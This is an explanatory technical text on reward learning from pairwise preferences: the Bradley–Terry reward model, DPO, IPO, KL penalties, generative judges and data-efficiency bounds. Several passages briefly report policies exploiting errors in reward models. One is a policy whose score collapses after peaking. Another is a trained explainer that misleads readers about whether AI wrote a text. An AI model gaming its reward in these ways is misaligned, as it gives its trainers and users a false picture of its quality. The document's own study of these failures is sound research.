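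Suppose the coffee robot learns in an office where the lounge is crowded 20% of the time, and the true reward for taking the lounge is 1 whether or not it is crowded. Let u be the learned reward for arriving in an empty lounge and w the learned reward for arriving in a crowded one. The data require only that 0.8u + 0.2w = 1. The robot then moves to an office where the lounge is crowded 40% of the time.

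| Learned u (empty) | Learned w (crowded) | Expected reward in the old office | Expected reward in the new office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | −43 | 1 | −10 |
| −8 | 37 | 1 | 10 |

All three rows fit the old office perfectly, but in the new one they could lead the robot to rate the lounge as terrible or wonderful. By the theorem, learned rewards that fit the old environment can give any expected reward in the new one to every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof uses the same calculation for each such action. One equation fixes the action's expected reward in the old environment, and another sets it to any chosen number in the new one. The two equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

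Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments avoid this problem. The judge sees where each action led, so her choices reveal separate rewards for arriving in an empty lounge and a crowded one. Potential shaping is also harmless in the new office if the discount factor stays the same, because the added terms don't depend on how likely each outcome is. But the new office may allow transitions that were impossible in the old one, such as finding the lounge locked, and the old comparisons don't constrain the rewards for those transitions.

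Theorem 4.2 also assumes that the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, u and w must be equal, so taking the lounge is worth 1 in both offices. But choosing this simpler form doesn't by itself make the learned reward reliable. If the judge cares whether the lounge is crowded when the robot arrives, the learned reward would be an average for the old office and would be wrong in the new one.

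## How does reward modelling for language models use the Bradley–Terry model?

People rating a chatbot almost never see the same two answers twice, so developers of language models can't estimate a separate preference probability for each pair. Instead, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a single function, the reward model, to all the comparisons at once. They then train the language model to give responses that score highly on the reward model.

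### Fitting a reward to labelled pairs

Liu and colleagues describe the standard pipeline, which starts with a language model trained to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, have people choose between pairs of its responses, and fit a reward model to those choices. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly, while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model.

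The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. The network turns a prompt x and response y into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of these to give a single score, r(x, y). In practice, training adjusts the whole network. If it adjusted only the weights in that sum, the fit would be a logistic regression on the differences between the numbers for the two responses being compared.

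The fit uses *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Let D be r(chosen) − r(rejected), with rewards measured in units of the noise scale, so that c = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the judge's actual choice is σ(D), where σ is the logistic function. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each labelled pair then contributes

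loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The logarithm lets the fit recover the size of the gap between two rewards. Suppose 100 people compare responses a and b, and 73 choose a. If D now stands for r(a) − r(b), the total loss is lowest when σ(D) = 0.73, so D is about 1. Without the logarithm, training would maximize 0.73 × σ(D) + 0.27 × (1 − σ(D)), which keeps rising as D grows, so the fit would show that a is better but not by how much. Nathan Lambert (2026) also warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these two objectives are different.

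Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is

−(1 − σ(D)) × (gradient of r(chosen) − gradient of r(rejected)).

Each step therefore raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor 1 − σ(D) weights the pair by the probability that the reward model assigned to the opposite choice.

| D | Probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Weight | Weight if 10% of labels are random |
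|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When D is negative, the reward model ranks the pair in the opposite order to the judge. A pair with D = −4 has about 55 times the weight of a pair with D = 4, so training concentrates on the pairs where the model's ranking differs from the judge's. The drawback is that some of these differences are due to the judge's mistakes. If a judge clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, that label gets almost the maximum weight.

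### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues dealt with such slips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought this method to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games or simulated robots and chose the better clip. A network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum of these rewards over a clip replaced r in the loss. The program alternated between training a policy on the current reward estimate and collecting new comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

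Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the time the person answers at random. The probability of the person's choice then becomes

0.9 × σ(D) + 0.05,

which always lies between 5% and 95%. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however large the gap is, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry model predicts almost none when the gap is large. The last column of the table shows the effect on training. A label that contradicts the reward model by 8 has a weight of almost 1 under the plain model but less than 0.01 with the allowance, because a slip is by far the likeliest explanation.

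These random errors carry no information about the reward gaps, but they are added to the Bradley–Terry errors, so a learner who knows their rate can correct for them and recover the gap from σ(D) = (P − 0.05)/0.9. If the true error rate is lower than the learner assumes, there may be no finite gap that matches the data. For example, if 97% of people agree about a pair, σ(D) would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

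Five years later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) established the method for language models. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but had no such training.

Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. As Lambert explains, these pairs are strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them among the rest of the data. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch and averaged their losses, which also stopped prompts with more responses from dominating. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, OpenAI could shift the scores so that human-written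 example answers averaged zero.

Developers have also tried to use the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from D, using a larger m when the labeler strongly preferred one response. The loss −log σ(D − m) then favours a larger reward gap for strong preferences, so the gap depends on the preference strength labelers report as well as on how often they agree. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

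### The best policy under a KL penalty

A reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable for responses unlike those it was trained on. A policy that simply maximizes the score may find responses that exploit its mistakes. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For a single prompt, it is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the new probability of response y, π_ref(y) is its reference probability, and both sums run over all responses. The second sum is the *KL divergence* of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

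The policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*.

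Suppose β = 1 and three responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the first row of the table.

| Rewards | Probabilities under the best penalized policy |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
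| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 |

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, but doubling the rewards concentrates it much more on high-reward responses, just as halving β would.

The scale of the rewards depends partly on the judges' noise. Suppose a second group of judges is noisier, with c = 2 instead of 1. Their choices between the same three responses are closer to even, so a reward model fitted with c = 1 gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With the same β, the policy then chooses the best response only 51% of the time instead of 67%. Each response is as good as it was before, so developers have to adjust β to the scale of each reward model.

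In the first row, the policy chooses the best response over the middle one at odds of 2.7 to 1, the same odds at which judges prefer it. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy reproduces the judges' choice frequencies, including their errors. Its expected reward is about 1.58, against 2 for a policy that always gives the best response. As β shrinks, the penalized optimum approaches the policy with the highest expected reward, but the penalty protects less against mistakes in the reward model.

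Some training algorithms discard the scale by design. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, gives this formula for training on reasoning tasks. If a prompt has two responses, rewards of 0 and 100 become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 0.2. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of trade-offs between prompts, correcting a dangerous medical error would then count no more than a slight improvement elsewhere, even if the reward model had measured both gaps correctly. For agent tasks, the GLM-5 developers only subtract the average, which preserves the gaps.

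### Replacing the reward with the policy

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used the formula for the penalized optimum to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up terms for every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

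loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

The substitution holds in the three-response example. The best response's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.665, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.69. The middle response's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.245, so its log ratio is −0.31. The difference between the two log ratios is 1, which equals the true reward gap.

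Developers can minimize this loss directly on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning because the language model doesn't have to generate new responses during training. With unlimited, sufficiently varied data, DPO finds the penalized optimum if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the *policy class* (the set of all policies that the network can represent) contains that optimum. If the optimum lies outside the class, DPO still finds the policy in the class that best fits the comparisons, but another policy in the class may have a higher value.

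### When the network is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method of fitting a reward model and then optimizing the policy. It assumes unlimited Bradley–Terry data and perfect optimization, and measures each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, both the two-stage method and DPO find that policy. If only the policy class is too small, the two-stage method still finds the best available policy, but DPO can do worse, and collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always help it. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO finds the optimal policy and the two-stage method can miss it. If both are too limited, either method can do better. They perform equally well if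 the rewards the model can represent are exactly those the available policies imply, though DPO with new comparisons can then outperform both.

DPO can go wrong when the policy class is too small. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with rewards of 0, 0, 9 and 2. The reference policy gives each one 25% of the time, β = 1, and the network can only give A, B and C equal probabilities. A, B and C have an average reward of 3, so the best available policy gives them more often and reduces D to 11%. The two-stage method finds this policy. DPO instead chooses the probabilities that best match the judges' choices. D beats A and B 88% of the time each and almost always loses to C, so it wins 59% of its comparisons, and DPO raises it to 32%. The penalized value is 2.83 for the two-stage method and 2.67 for DPO, which is lower than the unchanged reference policy's 2.75.

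DPO with a restricted network makes the same error as choosing policies by win rate, because it in effect averages the preference probabilities before converting them into rewards. C's lead of 7 over D therefore has little more effect than a lead of 3 would.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the weaker part more often. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so to match the penalized optimum it must also predict at each token how good the possible continuations are. The InstructGPT developers could therefore train a 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters. For the same reason, DPO can need more comparisons than reward modelling.

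Their experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. The two-stage method did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they restricted the learned reward model instead. Both results match the theory, but the models were very small by current standards and each experiment used only three random seeds.

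### Unanimous labels

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), Azar and colleagues raised a different objection, which applies even when the network can represent any policy. If everyone who compares two responses chooses the same one, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. Dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite, so the fitted policy never gives the losing response, however strong the KL penalty is.

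Unanimity is common in small samples, and certain when each pair has only one label. If 90% of people would choose the first response, there is still a 35% chance that ten judges all choose it.

Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which uses the preference probability itself in place of the log-odds. The policy maximizes its chance of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy, minus the KL penalty. By the same derivation as before, the solution is the reference probability times exp(win chance/β), normalized. A win chance can't exceed 1, so the exponent stays finite. For each labelled pair, the loss is the squared difference between 1/(2β) and

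log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).

The next table shows the resulting probability of the first response when there are only two responses and the reference and comparison policies both give each response probability 1/2.

| Share of judges choosing the first response | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
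| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

With β = 10, increasing agreement from 99% to 100% raises the DPO probability from 0.61 to 1, while the IPO probability hardly changes. IPO's lower probabilities in the other rows aren't an advantage in themselves, because its β is on a different scale and developers could choose a smaller value.

The drawback of IPO is that it maximizes a win rate against a fixed opponent, so it would treat Whitfill and Slocum's medical and spelling corrections as almost equally valuable, since nearly everyone prefers both. But if the labels are unanimous, a Bradley–Terry fit to them couldn't recover the difference either, because they contain no information about which correction is more valuable.

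Azar and colleagues thought that the problem is less severe for the two-stage method in practice because reward models don't fit their data perfectly, which keeps the gaps finite. DPO lacks this accidental protection. Developers also limit the fit on purpose, and Lambert reports that they usually train a reward model on each comparison only once. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random errors doesn't solve the problem, because when raters all prefer the same response in a pair, the best fit is still an infinite gap.

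### Reward modelling in 2026

By 2026, Bradley–Terry reward models played a much smaller role in training leading open models. Many tasks have answers that a program can check, so developers don't need to infer a reward for them from preferences. *GLM-5* describes training on mathematics, science and code with rewards that depend only on whether the result is right. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checks for logic, code and instruction following, and a model that checks answers in science and mathematics.

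For tasks without a checkable answer, several developers now use a *generative judge*, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score or verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models and has the model in training judge responses, using written criteria called rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. The developers found that this needed only a small set of human annotations. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt, scoring both and ranking them. For the later models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers instead compare each response with a fixed one from Gemma 4 and average the scores over the rubrics.

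Some of these judges still use the Bradley–Terry model. Step 3.5 Flash trains its judge on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss, as in an ordinary reward model. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference response, and its confidence, converted into a Bradley–Terry win rate, serves as the reward. A win rate can't exceed 1, which limits how much a policy can gain from an error in the judge but also compresses large gaps in reward.

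Other judges learn from a reward of 1 for agreeing with the human label and 0 for disagreeing. If 73% of people prefer response a, such a judge maximizes its expected reward by choosing a every time. Its verdicts therefore reveal only the order of the responses, not the 73%. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) objects that this kind of training ignores the probabilities behind preferences and gives every pair the same weight, whether or not the judge already ranks it correctly.

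Feng and colleagues' alternative keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The judge writes several assessments of a response, and after each one it gives a probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. The average of these probabilities, v, is the response's strength, and the chance that response a beats response b is v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). The gradient again gives more weight to pairs that the judge ranks wrongly. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following and mathematics, the method consistently beat earlier ways of training generative judges, which were often less accurate than a plain Bradley–Terry reward model.

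Developers still use plain Bradley–Terry reward models when they want one that is cheap, open or specialized. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 76,000 prompts, though it describes the model's scores as unbounded and noisy. *IdeaReward* (2026) applies the standard loss to research ideas, taking some of the preferences from peer reviews and citation counts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between a coding agent's attempts at a task. The resulting scores can separate attempts that a pass-or-fail test treats as equal. The fit penalizes large scores, because otherwise an attempt that won all its comparisons would get an infinite score.

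A reward model can fit people's preferences well even when those preferences favour the wrong thing. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, who chose between explanations meant to help readers tell whether AI had written a text. It fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to these choices and trained a language model against those models. The trained language model often pointed to signs of human authorship even when AI had written the text.

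Developers disagree about whether generative judges are better than Bradley–Terry reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative judges generalized better, which reduces the risk that a policy learns to exploit them. Lambert (November 2026) says that generative judges still tend to score lower than existing reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy. The GLM-5 developers combine fixed rules, generative judges and models that score finished answers. In their experience, the scoring models give steadier signals than generative judges but are easier to exploit.

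Accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how useful a judge is for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against several judges and rated the results on an Elo scale. One judge had learned from preference data and reasoned before answering. The policy trained against it peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was at 542. In a separate experiment with judges saved at different stages of training, the most accurate judge didn't produce the best policy.

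## How much comparison data does a fitted reward need?

A reward fitted to a limited number of comparisons contains errors, even if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward tends to choose responses whose reward is overestimated, so an error that is small on average can still lead to a bad policy. The choice of pairs to compare can therefore matter more than the number of comparisons.

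### An error bound for a fixed dataset

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a learner that has n comparisons and can't ask for more. They assume a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, such as the numbers that feed a reward model's final layer. The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gaps, taken over the pairs in the dataset, is at most

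(C/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

C is a constant, and γ is the lowest slope of the logistic curve over the reward gaps that could occur. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The number of possible prompts and responses doesn't appear in the bound, because every comparison helps estimate the same d weights.

But the average covers only pairs in the dataset, and the policy's choice may depend on other gaps. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which the fitted policy can fail no matter how large n is. To make their two abstract features concrete, suppose one is padding, which lowers the true reward by 1, and the other is citing a source, which raises it by 0.1. The judge compares the two padded responses with each other n − 1 times. She compares a padded response with a concise one only once, and neither cites a source.

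| Response | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky label |
|---|---|---|
| Padded, with source | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Padded, no source | −1 | 1.36 |
| Concise, no source | 0 | 0 |
| Concise, with source | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In that single comparison, the judge picks the padded response 27% of the time. When that happens, the fit gives padding the largest weight the example allows, about 1.36 when n is large, because it has no other evidence about padding. The learner then chooses the padded response with a source and loses 1.0 compared with the best response. More comparisons between the two padded responses can't correct this. The problem also barely affects the average error, since with 10,000 comparisons, an error of 2.36 in one pair contributes only about 0.02 to the root-mean-square error.

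### Coverage and pessimism

A dataset *covers* a policy well if its comparisons are enough to estimate the rewards of the responses the policy gives. One common measure is the ratio of how often the policy gives a response to how often that response appears in the data. If the policy gives a response half the time and that response accounts for 1 in 1,000 responses in the data, the ratio is 500. If the response is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite.

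Responses missing from the comparison data are dangerous because the data can't correct their fitted rewards. A reward that is too low can make the learner miss a good response, while one that is too high moves the policy towards that response. Among many missing responses, some will probably have rewards that are too high.

The reward of a response missing from the data can still be estimated if other responses share its features. The judge never sees the concise response with a source, but the many comparisons between padded responses show how much a source adds to the reward. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues therefore measure coverage by features. Relative to the concise response without a source, their measure is about 1 for adding a source and about √n for adding padding. Multiplying this measure by the error bound gives the possible error in a response's reward. This error shrinks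 as n grows for a source, but not for padding, where the factor √n cancels the improvement.

Their remedy is a *pessimistic* estimate:

1. Collect all the weights that lie within the error bound of the fitted weights.
2. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these weights give it, relative to a baseline.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If the collection contains the true weights, no policy's score exceeds its true value. When the baseline is the concise response without a source, it scores 0 and both padded responses score −0.9 or less, so the learner avoids padding even after the unlucky label.

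The same reasoning works in general. The chosen policy is worth at least its score, which is at least the best policy's score. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's value and its score. This difference depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, so the data needn't cover the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, among problems with the same coverage, no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor.

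Calculating this score for a neural network is usually impractical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. This works only if the reference policy resembles the policy that produced the data.

A pessimistic learner also can't find a good response it has no evidence about. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Foster and colleagues that, in the worst case, a learner starting from a base policy needs roughly as many samples as the coverage ratio between the best policy and the base policy. If the base policy gives the best response once in a million attempts, the learner may need about a million samples.

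### Diminishing returns

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much a policy can gain from more comparisons when there is always a better response to find. They treat the reward of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve with spread σ, so comparing some responses reveals nothing about the others. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, the average reward can rise by at most

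σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines a limit from the number of comparisons with a limit from the KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The KL limit is similar, because a policy that gives only the top one in N of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of log N. If p = 1 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and at most 5.4σ with a million, an increase of 38%.

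Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves this rate up to a constant factor, with either error-free or Bradley–Terry labels. They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a looser limit lets the policy exploit errors in the fitted reward. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the judge, and they fitted much smaller reward models to up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

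The growth is much slower than the 1/√n rate might suggest because Zhu and colleagues measure the distance from the best policy in a problem with a fixed number of features, while Aouad and colleagues measure progress through an open-ended supply of unrelated responses.

### Lopsided pairs

Some comparisons also give more information than others. Suppose two candidates have rewards of 6 and 7, with c = 1, and the learner has to find the better one. The judge can compare them with each other or compare each with a third response. The table gives the total number of comparisons needed for the better candidate to lead by two standard errors.

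| Method | Win rates | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each against an opponent with reward 0 | 99.75% and 99.91% | 11,000 |
| Each against an opponent with reward 3 | 95.3% and 98.2% | 580 |
| Each against an opponent with reward 6 | 50% and 73% | 67 |
| Head to head | 73% for the better one | 15 |

Against the weakest opponent, both candidates win almost every time. In 5,500 comparisons each, the worse candidate loses about 14 times and the better one about 5 times, and only these few losses distinguish them. When the two are compared directly, the same difference in reward makes the better one win 73% of the time.

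The cause is the flat end of the logistic curve. If rewards can differ by up to R, a small error in a probability there can become an error about e^R times as large in the reward. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, this factor comes from γ, the curve's lowest slope over the possible reward gaps. If gaps can reach 10, γ is about 1/22,000, compared with 1/4 for equal rewards, so the guarantee requires about 30 million times as many comparisons. This is a worst case, because the bound applies the lowest slope to every pair.

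### Replacing the opponent

Xie and colleagues suspected in 2024 that learners that collect comparisons as they go couldn't avoid the exponential factor. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that they can. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the opponent close to the policy it is training:

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
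2. In each round, have the judge compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent, and refit the policy. The training objective is the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that the fit expects to beat the opponent often.
3. After a set number of rounds, make the resulting policy the new opponent and start again.

As long as the opponent is much worse than the best response, the best response beats it almost every time. A policy that wins nearly as often must also be clearly better than the opponent, so each new opponent improves on the last by at least a constant amount. After about R replacements, the opponent is close to the best. Chen and colleagues show that if a response is at most 1 unit better than the opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability, whereas the earlier factor was exponential in R.

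The whole procedure needs about d × R⁷ × log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the best policy, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The proof assumes that one of the candidates is correct, that the preference probabilities are linear in d known features of each pair, and that the best policy isn't too far from the reference policy in KL divergence. R⁷ is still a large factor, and it doesn't fall below e^R until R is about 21.5, where the better response wins at odds of 2 billion to 1. The result is more useful as a proof that exponential growth is avoidable than as an estimate of how much data to collect.

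Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model as the judge. They compared it with repeated rounds of DPO and with XPO, an earlier method that adds a bonus based on reward. The table gives results after three iterations. The judge used in training also produced the scores in the first two columns.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | Average length |
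|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO's clearest gain is on AlpacaEval 2.0, but Chen and colleagues consider such benchmarks a poor guide to how well these algorithms work because they use a different judge. On the measures they prefer, SE-POPO beats XPO by only 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points. Its responses were also slightly longer than DPO's, which they attribute to the simplified bonus.

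A separate test of the opponent supports the theory more strongly. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports training one model on pairs from its current policy and another on pairs that included a response from the original model. After three iterations, their win rates were almost equal, at 92.5% and 91.7%, but their average rewards were 0.21 and −2.63. The second model had learned to beat the original model without becoming nearly as good as the first.

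### Exploring with and without a bonus

SE-POPO's bonus encourages the policy to try responses whose rewards are uncertain. A learner with a KL penalty may not need such a bonus. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a learner that fits a reward by maximum likelihood and uses the policy that maximizes that reward minus the KL penalty, with no adjustment for uncertainty. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is in a finite list of candidates.

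This *greedy* method works because the penalized optimum keeps sampling every response that the reference policy gives. Let η be 1/β, so that a larger η means a weaker penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's probability for any response is between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. At η = 1, a response with a reference probability of 10% stays between 3.7% and 27%, whatever the fitted reward.

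The penalty also makes the objective less sensitive to errors in the fitted reward. Near the optimum, the loss in penalized value is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks like 1/n with n comparisons. Reducing the loss to ε with a fixed dataset therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². When the learner collects its own comparisons, its total loss over T rounds grows like log T, compared with √T for ordinary problems without a penalty.

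For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed also includes a factor of 6η × e^(2η+1), which again grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. This makes the result less useful for finding the best policy. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 1 and equal reference probabilities. At η = 1, the factor is about 120, but the penalized optimum gives the better response only 73% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires weakening the penalty to η = 4.6, which increases the factor to about 730,000.

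The guarantee also requires the dataset to cover the reference policy. It therefore doesn't apply to Zhu and colleagues' example if the reference policy ever gives the concise response with a source, because that response never appears in the data.

In simulations with six actions and η = 1, the greedy method learned at a similar rate to methods with a bonus but had a slightly higher total loss. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, improved the theory by removing the *eluder dimension*, a measure of how often new examples can surprise a learner, which is large for complex reward functions. They find that greedy sampling has a better bound than methods with a bonus when the penalty is strong, and a worse one when it is weak.

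DEPO, a recent method by Zhang and colleagues, calculates such a bonus. It represents each response by 512 numbers derived from the language model's internal activations and records how the responses in past comparisons differed. The bonus is larger for pairs that differ in ways that few past comparisons covered. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score subtracts essentially the same measure of uncertainty, since a learner with a fixed dataset should avoid responses it can't check. A learner that can ask for more comparisons should request them where it is uncertain.

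DEPO's bound improves when the comparisons are varied, but it still has a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights. In the same three-iteration test as SE-POPO, DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.2% for SE-POPO's training method, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.5 points on each figure. Both methods were also tested on programming, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. DEPO's lead was larger on easy problems, where it solved 62.5%, against 58.2% for SE-POPO's method and 56.1% for the untrained model. On hard problems, the figures were 9.7%, 9.2% and 6.9%.

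### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that matter when judging in advance how useful a dataset will be. The *margin* of a pair is its true reward gap. *Connectivity* extends the earlier idea of a connected drawing to any kind of reward function and makes it a matter of degree. For any two candidate reward functions, one can divide the mean squared difference between the gaps they assign to the training pairs by the variance of the difference between their rewards on test responses. The connectivity λ is the lowest such ratio for any two candidates. If λ is small, two reward functions can almost agree on every pair in the data and still disagree widely on the test responses.

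For linear rewards, λ corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences in the data. In the padding example, this eigenvalue is 1/n because only one of the n comparisons involves padding. Connectivity is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the gaps between test responses is at most a constant times (complexity of the reward functions)/λ. The complexity term shrinks as the data grow. A second bound concerns the share of test pairs that the fit puts in the right order. The fit can only reverse a pair if its error is at least as large as the pair's margin, so for any k > 0,

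accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k².

For example, if 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the mean squared error is 0.04, the accuracy is at least 86%. The first bound is more useful for finding the best policy because it limits the errors in the gaps themselves.

In synthetic tests with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the rewards but spaced them evenly, which widened the narrowest margins. Accuracy rose, mostly with small datasets and for pairs whose rewards had been close. They also varied the rejected responses. When these were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, connectivity and accuracy were both low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the responses to maximize connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

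They then fitted a linear reward to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
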